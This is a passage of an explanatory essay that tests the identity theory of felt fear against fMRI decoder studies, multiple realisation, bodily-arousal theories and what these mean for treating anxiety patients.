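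This result fits the identity theory. Place identified experiences with brain processes, not with bodily reactions such as sweating, so he could expect the feeling and the reaction to have different bases in the brain. The result is also consistent with what the carbon dioxide test suggested about the amygdala.

### One pattern across the brain

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear*, scanned 67 volunteers as they looked at pictures of threatening animals, people and scenes. The researchers told them to imagine being there and to rate their fear from 1 to 5 after each picture, while still in the scanner. They then tested the resulting decoder on 20 new people and on the 31 volunteers from the animal study.

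The results show how much an accuracy figure depends on what researchers ask of a decoder:

| What the decoder had to do | Original 67 people | 20 new people |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the more fearful of two averaged scans from one person, one high in fear and one low | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Predict the ratings from each person's scans, averaged by level of fear (correlation within a person) | 0.89 | 0.87 |
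| Predict the ratings for the averaged scans of everyone together (correlation) | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Predict one person's rating of one picture (average correlation) | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The figures for the original 67 people also come from fair tests, because the researchers predicted each person's ratings with a decoder trained on other people. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the decoder is very good at telling a person's high fear from her low fear. But a correlation of 0.38 means that it accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in her ratings of single pictures. Felt fear occurs one episode at a time, so the last row bears most directly on the identity theory. Even there, the prediction beat chance for 61 of the 67 people.

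Activity in the amygdala alone predicted the original volunteers' ratings with a correlation of 0.26, less than half the 0.57 for the whole brain. A network of cortical areas that LeDoux and others associate with consciousness also did worse than the whole brain. About 10,000 randomly chosen voxels did almost as well as the whole brain, provided they came from several brain systems. Zhou and colleagues concluded that felt fear depends on activity across many systems and not on a "fear centre".

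This gives the identity theorist a candidate for N, a single broad pattern that predicts fear in different people. The best evidence for it is that the decoder also worked on the volunteers from the animal study, with a correlation of 0.56, even though a different laboratory had scanned them as they looked at different pictures. The earlier animal decoder did poorly on the new volunteers, with correlations below 0.27.

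Côté and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2024), in *Are Different Kinds of Subjective Fears Represented Differently in the Human Brain?*, suggest that a lasting fear of spiders draws on personal memories that a picture of a ravine does not call up. They compared the two sets of scans in 214 brain regions and found that several, including visual areas and the amygdala, predicted lasting fears better than fear of situations. This difference does not show that the patterns differ in kind, because the volunteers in the animal study were chosen for their strong fears, which may be easier to predict.

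The broad pattern did not extend to conditioned threat. In two earlier experiments, people had learned that one sound or image might bring a shock and that another was safe. The decoder picked out the threatening one 57 per cent of the time in one experiment and 62 per cent in the other, not reliably better than chance. A decoder that other researchers had trained on conditioning picked out the threatening image 93 per cent of the time, but it did not predict fear ratings.

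LeDoux would say that people can react to a warning signal without feeling afraid. Or they may have dreaded the coming shock, and the decoder had never learned to recognise dread. *A neural signature for the subjective experience of threat anticipation under uncertainty* describes a decoder trained on people's anxiety as they waited for something unpleasant. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with that anxiety but only 0.23 with fear of pictures. This suggests that the walker's dread before she enters the forest and her terror when the bear appears may be different brain states, although she might call both fear.

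### Horror films and a live snake

People in a scanner looking at photographs are usually only a little afraid. Feng Zhou and Benjamin Becker, who had worked on the picture decoder, tested the existing decoders on horror films (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Capturing dynamic fear experiences in naturalistic contexts*). Seventy-six people watched a seven-and-a-half-minute film in the scanner, and 36 others watched a longer extract from *The Conjuring 2*. Separate groups of thirty watched the same films outside the scanner and rated their fear continuously. Their ratings agreed well, so the researchers used the average as a measure of what the people in the scanner felt. Neither the animal decoder nor the picture decoder tracked the rise and fall of fear in either film.

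The new decoder used the activity of 463 brain regions and their connectivity, meaning how closely the activity of each pair rises and falls together. Because there are 106,953 pairs, more than 99 per cent of its inputs were connections. The researchers trained it on 51 people who rated clips of about forty seconds, and it predicted the ratings of 25 others with a correlation of 0.67. It also tracked fear through the short film in those 25, with an average correlation of 0.44, and through *The Conjuring 2*, with one of 0.36. In another 63 people, it distinguished fear from equally arousing disgust 84 per cent of the time.

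If felt fear is a brain state, these results suggest that the state may consist in how brain regions act together rather than in how active each one is. The figures for the two horror films are less direct evidence about felt fear than those for the clips, because they rely on other people's average ratings, which may not match what the scanned viewer felt.

The film decoder also shows why predicting fear well does not establish where in the brain it occurs. Of the 463 regions, 321 could predict the fear ratings from their own activity and connections. When the researchers removed any one of nine large networks and retrained the decoder, it did almost as well. Most of these 321 regions may predict fear because their activity reflects its causes or effects, just as crooked pictures in any room of a house are evidence of an earthquake because it moved them.

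Seppälä, Putkinen and colleagues (2025), in *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals in the human brain*, used a more frightening stimulus. They scanned 33 women who were afraid of snakes while an experimenter held either a live constrictor or a houseplant close to each woman's abdomen, at her feet, or at the far side of the room. On a scale from 0 to 10, the women's average fear rating was 4.6 for the snake and 0.3 for the plant.

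As fear rose, activity increased in the brainstem, in visual areas, and in areas that direct attention and prepare movement. The amygdala was more active as fear fell, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues had found with photographs. Seppälä and colleagues also found that the amygdala's responses to the snake grew stronger during the session, and suggested that the amygdala helps people adapt to a threat. They looked at each part of the brain separately and did not train a decoder, so the amygdala might still contribute to a wider pattern. But anyone who identifies fear with high amygdala activity would have to say that these women became more afraid as their fear ratings went down.

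In fifteen of the women, they also used a radioactive tracer to study the brain's own opioids, chemicals that can dampen pain and distress. To protect the snake from radiation, they secretly replaced it with a rubber one, and only one woman noticed. More of the tracer attached to opioid receptors when the women were afraid, which usually means the brain is releasing less of its own opioids, though the receptors themselves may have changed. An identity theorist may therefore need N to include brain chemistry, which functional MRI does not measure directly.

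### Heights, spiders and other people

The strongest evidence against a single broad state comes from Wang, Kragel and Satpute (2024), in *Neural Predictors of Fear Depend on the Situation*. They showed 21 people clips of about twenty seconds and had them rate their fear after each one. According to Northeastern University's *Afraid of spiders?*, the clips showed the view of someone looking down from a steep ledge, facing a large spider, or in a tense social situation such as giving a talk. The researchers moved a small window through the brain and trained a separate decoder at each position, rather than one decoder on the whole brain. They then checked whether the activity that predicted fear in one situation also predicted it in the others.

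The vast majority of brain regions that carried information about fear did so only in some situations. Ajay Satpute, whose laboratory ran the study, said that the amygdala seemed to predict fear of heights but not fear in some of the other situations. The researchers concluded that fear is probably "a collection of multiple heterogeneous brain states" rather than a single pattern. Barrett's theory predicts this, but the sample of 21 people was small.

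If they are right, fear may have several physical bases within one person, which Putnam's critics had asked for real evidence of. Of the four conditions in Polger and Shapiro's test, the result comes closest to meeting the requirement that the states belong to one kind, since the participants rated all three on the same scale of fear. But the experimenters chose that scale, and a shared scale doesn't show that the states feel the same. People can rate toothache and sunburn on a single scale of pain even though the two feel different.

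The states must also differ in kind when we classify them by their physical makeup. The patterns that predicted fear did differ between situations, but the fear itself might not have. A region that tracks how near a spider is will predict fear of spiders, and one that tracks the depth of a drop will predict fear of heights. These regions track what the person sees, and the differences between them may play no more part in producing the feeling than a corkscrew's colour does in pulling a cork. Satpute said he didn't want a model that merely detects that someone is looking at a spider. The researchers varied the clips within each situation to reduce this risk, but they could not show that the differences help to produce the feeling, which is the most important condition.

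Finally, the differences have to exceed ordinary variation. Varying the clips also helps with this, because it shows how much responses to two clips of the same kind differ. But with so few participants, it is hard to say whether one woman's fears of spiders and heights differ more than two women's fears of spiders do. So the study gives a good candidate for multiple realisation but does not establish it.

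An identity theorist could reply that a single broad state remains possible, because a decoder that uses only a small area of the brain at a time can miss a pattern that exists only across the whole brain. The whole-brain decoders' success with new people supports this reply, but their failures with conditioned threat and horror films count against it.

She could instead divide fear into narrower states, such as fear of heights, of spiders and of social threat. Like the division between dread and panic, this is legitimate only if people can detect a psychological difference without looking at the brain. They probably can, since looking over a cliff and forgetting a speech feel different to most people. In announcing the film decoder's publication, the University of Hong Kong (HKU, 2025) also reported a drug trial in which the hormone oxytocin reduced both felt fear and the decoder's response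 to frightening social scenes, but not to other frightening scenes. If researchers can reduce one kind of fear without the other, they have some reason to count the two separately. The theorist would still have to explain what makes both of them fear.

A more abstract pattern might supply that account. A tune played in a different key may have none of its original notes, but it keeps the same intervals between them. Similarly, fear of spiders and fear of heights might involve different cells and regions that stand in the same relations to one another. All fear could then be one kind, but nobody has yet described these relations. If the only shared relations turn out to be that danger causes the state and the state causes flight, the proposal is no different from functionalism.

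### Does fear have its own heartbeat?

James would have looked in the body for what all kinds of fear have in common. Cannon objected that fear, rage and fever involve much the same bodily changes. To answer him, James would need a bodily pattern that occurs in every kind of fear and is absent from other states.

Recent evidence makes it doubtful that all fears share a single pattern. According to Northeastern University, Satpute's laboratory measured sweating and heart output in 2021 and found that they differed between fear of heights and fear of being chased by the police. Koppold, Lonsdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Intraindividual Variability Matters for the Correspondence Between Subjective Arousal, Valence, and Physiological Responses*, used data from samples of 695 and 64 people to compare two hypotheses about sweating and startle. One is that similar feelings go with similar bodily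 reactions. The other is that these reactions normally vary, even within one person, and the paper's title indicates that they think the evidence favors this second hypothesis.

*Are you afraid?* found bodily and brain patterns that recurred when people went through several frightening scenes in a partly immersive environment, along with patterns specific to each scene. But the study compared fear only with a calm baseline. Excitement or anger might have produced the same recurring patterns, so the finding does not answer Cannon's objection.

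In HKU's *Mind over Matter* (2026), Becker illustrates why a racing heart is not enough to identify fear with two people on a rollercoaster, one terrified and the other thrilled, whose hearts race in the same way. *A neurofunctional signature of affective arousal generalizes across valence domains* supports him on a related point. Its decoder for how stirred up people feel, developed with 96 people, distinguished that feeling from the body's arousal.

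Some evidence favours James. Calvet Mirabent and three colleagues (2026) presented *Autonomic Arousal Mediates the Relationship Between Distributed Neural Threat Appraisal and Subjective Emotional Experience* at a European neuroscience conference. In their analysis, bodily arousal statistically linked the brain's appraisal of a threat to what people felt. This is the order of events James proposed, but an analysis of this kind usually assumes that order and does not prove it.

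The evidence is fairly strong against identifying fear with a particular combination of heart rate and sweating, but weaker against James's theory, which involves much more of the body than these two measures cover.

### What a good prediction leaves open

HKU's article describes the new decoders as objective measures of conscious emotional experience. This goes too far, because researchers train a decoder to match what people report. If some volunteers rate a thrill as fear, or play down their terror out of embarrassment, the decoder learns those mistakes too. When its prediction disagrees with a rating, the researchers count this as the decoder's error. They could reasonably come to trust it over one careless answer, as a doctor may trust a thermometer over a patient who says he has no fever. But their reason for trusting it would be that it agrees with people's reports in most cases, so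 it cannot show that people in general are wrong about what they feel.

To rate her fear, a person also has to do more than feel it: she has to attend to her state, compare it with earlier ones and choose a number. Someone facing a bear does none of this, at least not at first. Prefrontal areas may predict the number because they help people choose it, as Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues partly conceded.

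Even a perfect decoder would give only a correlation. For identity, Place also required an explanation of how the brain process leads people to report what they do, which a decoder's list of weights does not provide. Experiments that change the brain come closer to providing one. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues discuss a study in which doctors electrically stimulated the amygdalas of nine patients. Stronger stimulation produced stronger bodily reactions across the group, but only one patient reported fear and anxiety. This suggests that the amygdala does more to cause the bodily reaction than the feeling. Similar experiments on the patterns that decoders find could show which parts contribute to felt fear and which only accompany it.

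If researchers found a brain pattern that always produced felt fear when they switched it on, and the fear always ended when they switched it off, that pattern would be a much better candidate for N than any that decoders have supplied. An epiphenomenalist could still hold that the pattern causes the feeling rather than being identical to it, and Smart accepted that no experiment could rule this out.

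### Treating what patients feel

Felt fear and bodily reactions can differ, which matters for patients. Zhou and colleagues point out that laboratories test new anxiety drugs mainly by whether they reduce defensive responses in animals, whereas people go to a doctor because they feel afraid. In 2022 Taschereau-Dumouchel and four colleagues, including Lau and LeDoux, argued in *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"* that focusing on measurable responses has held treatment back. They wrote that researchers have built treatments around sweating and avoidance, which are easy to measure, and assumed that patients' feelings would improve as well. But they argued that feelings often do not match bodily reactions, and that treatments developed this way have mostly been disappointing. They thought that research on consciousness now gives psychiatrists a scientific way to study what their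 patients feel.

In 2018, Fanselow and a colleague had already attacked LeDoux's separation of feelings from defensive responses as a return to the "dark ages" of psychiatry. They held that reported fear and bodily reactions usually go together. The correlation of 0.43 in the animal study shows that they do on average, but it is too weak for a doctor to infer one patient's fear from her sweating. The drugs' disappointing results are less clear evidence, since a drug can fail for many reasons, such as differences between mice and people. Satpute says that drugs aimed at a particular circuit help only about half of patients, and suspects that the brain regions that matter vary with the person and the situation.

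The case for measuring felt fear doesn't depend on either explanation, or on whether the identity theory is true. A woman who avoids parties because they terrify her has not recovered if a drug stops her hands from sweating but she is still terrified, and her doctor can find out whether she is still afraid only by asking her.
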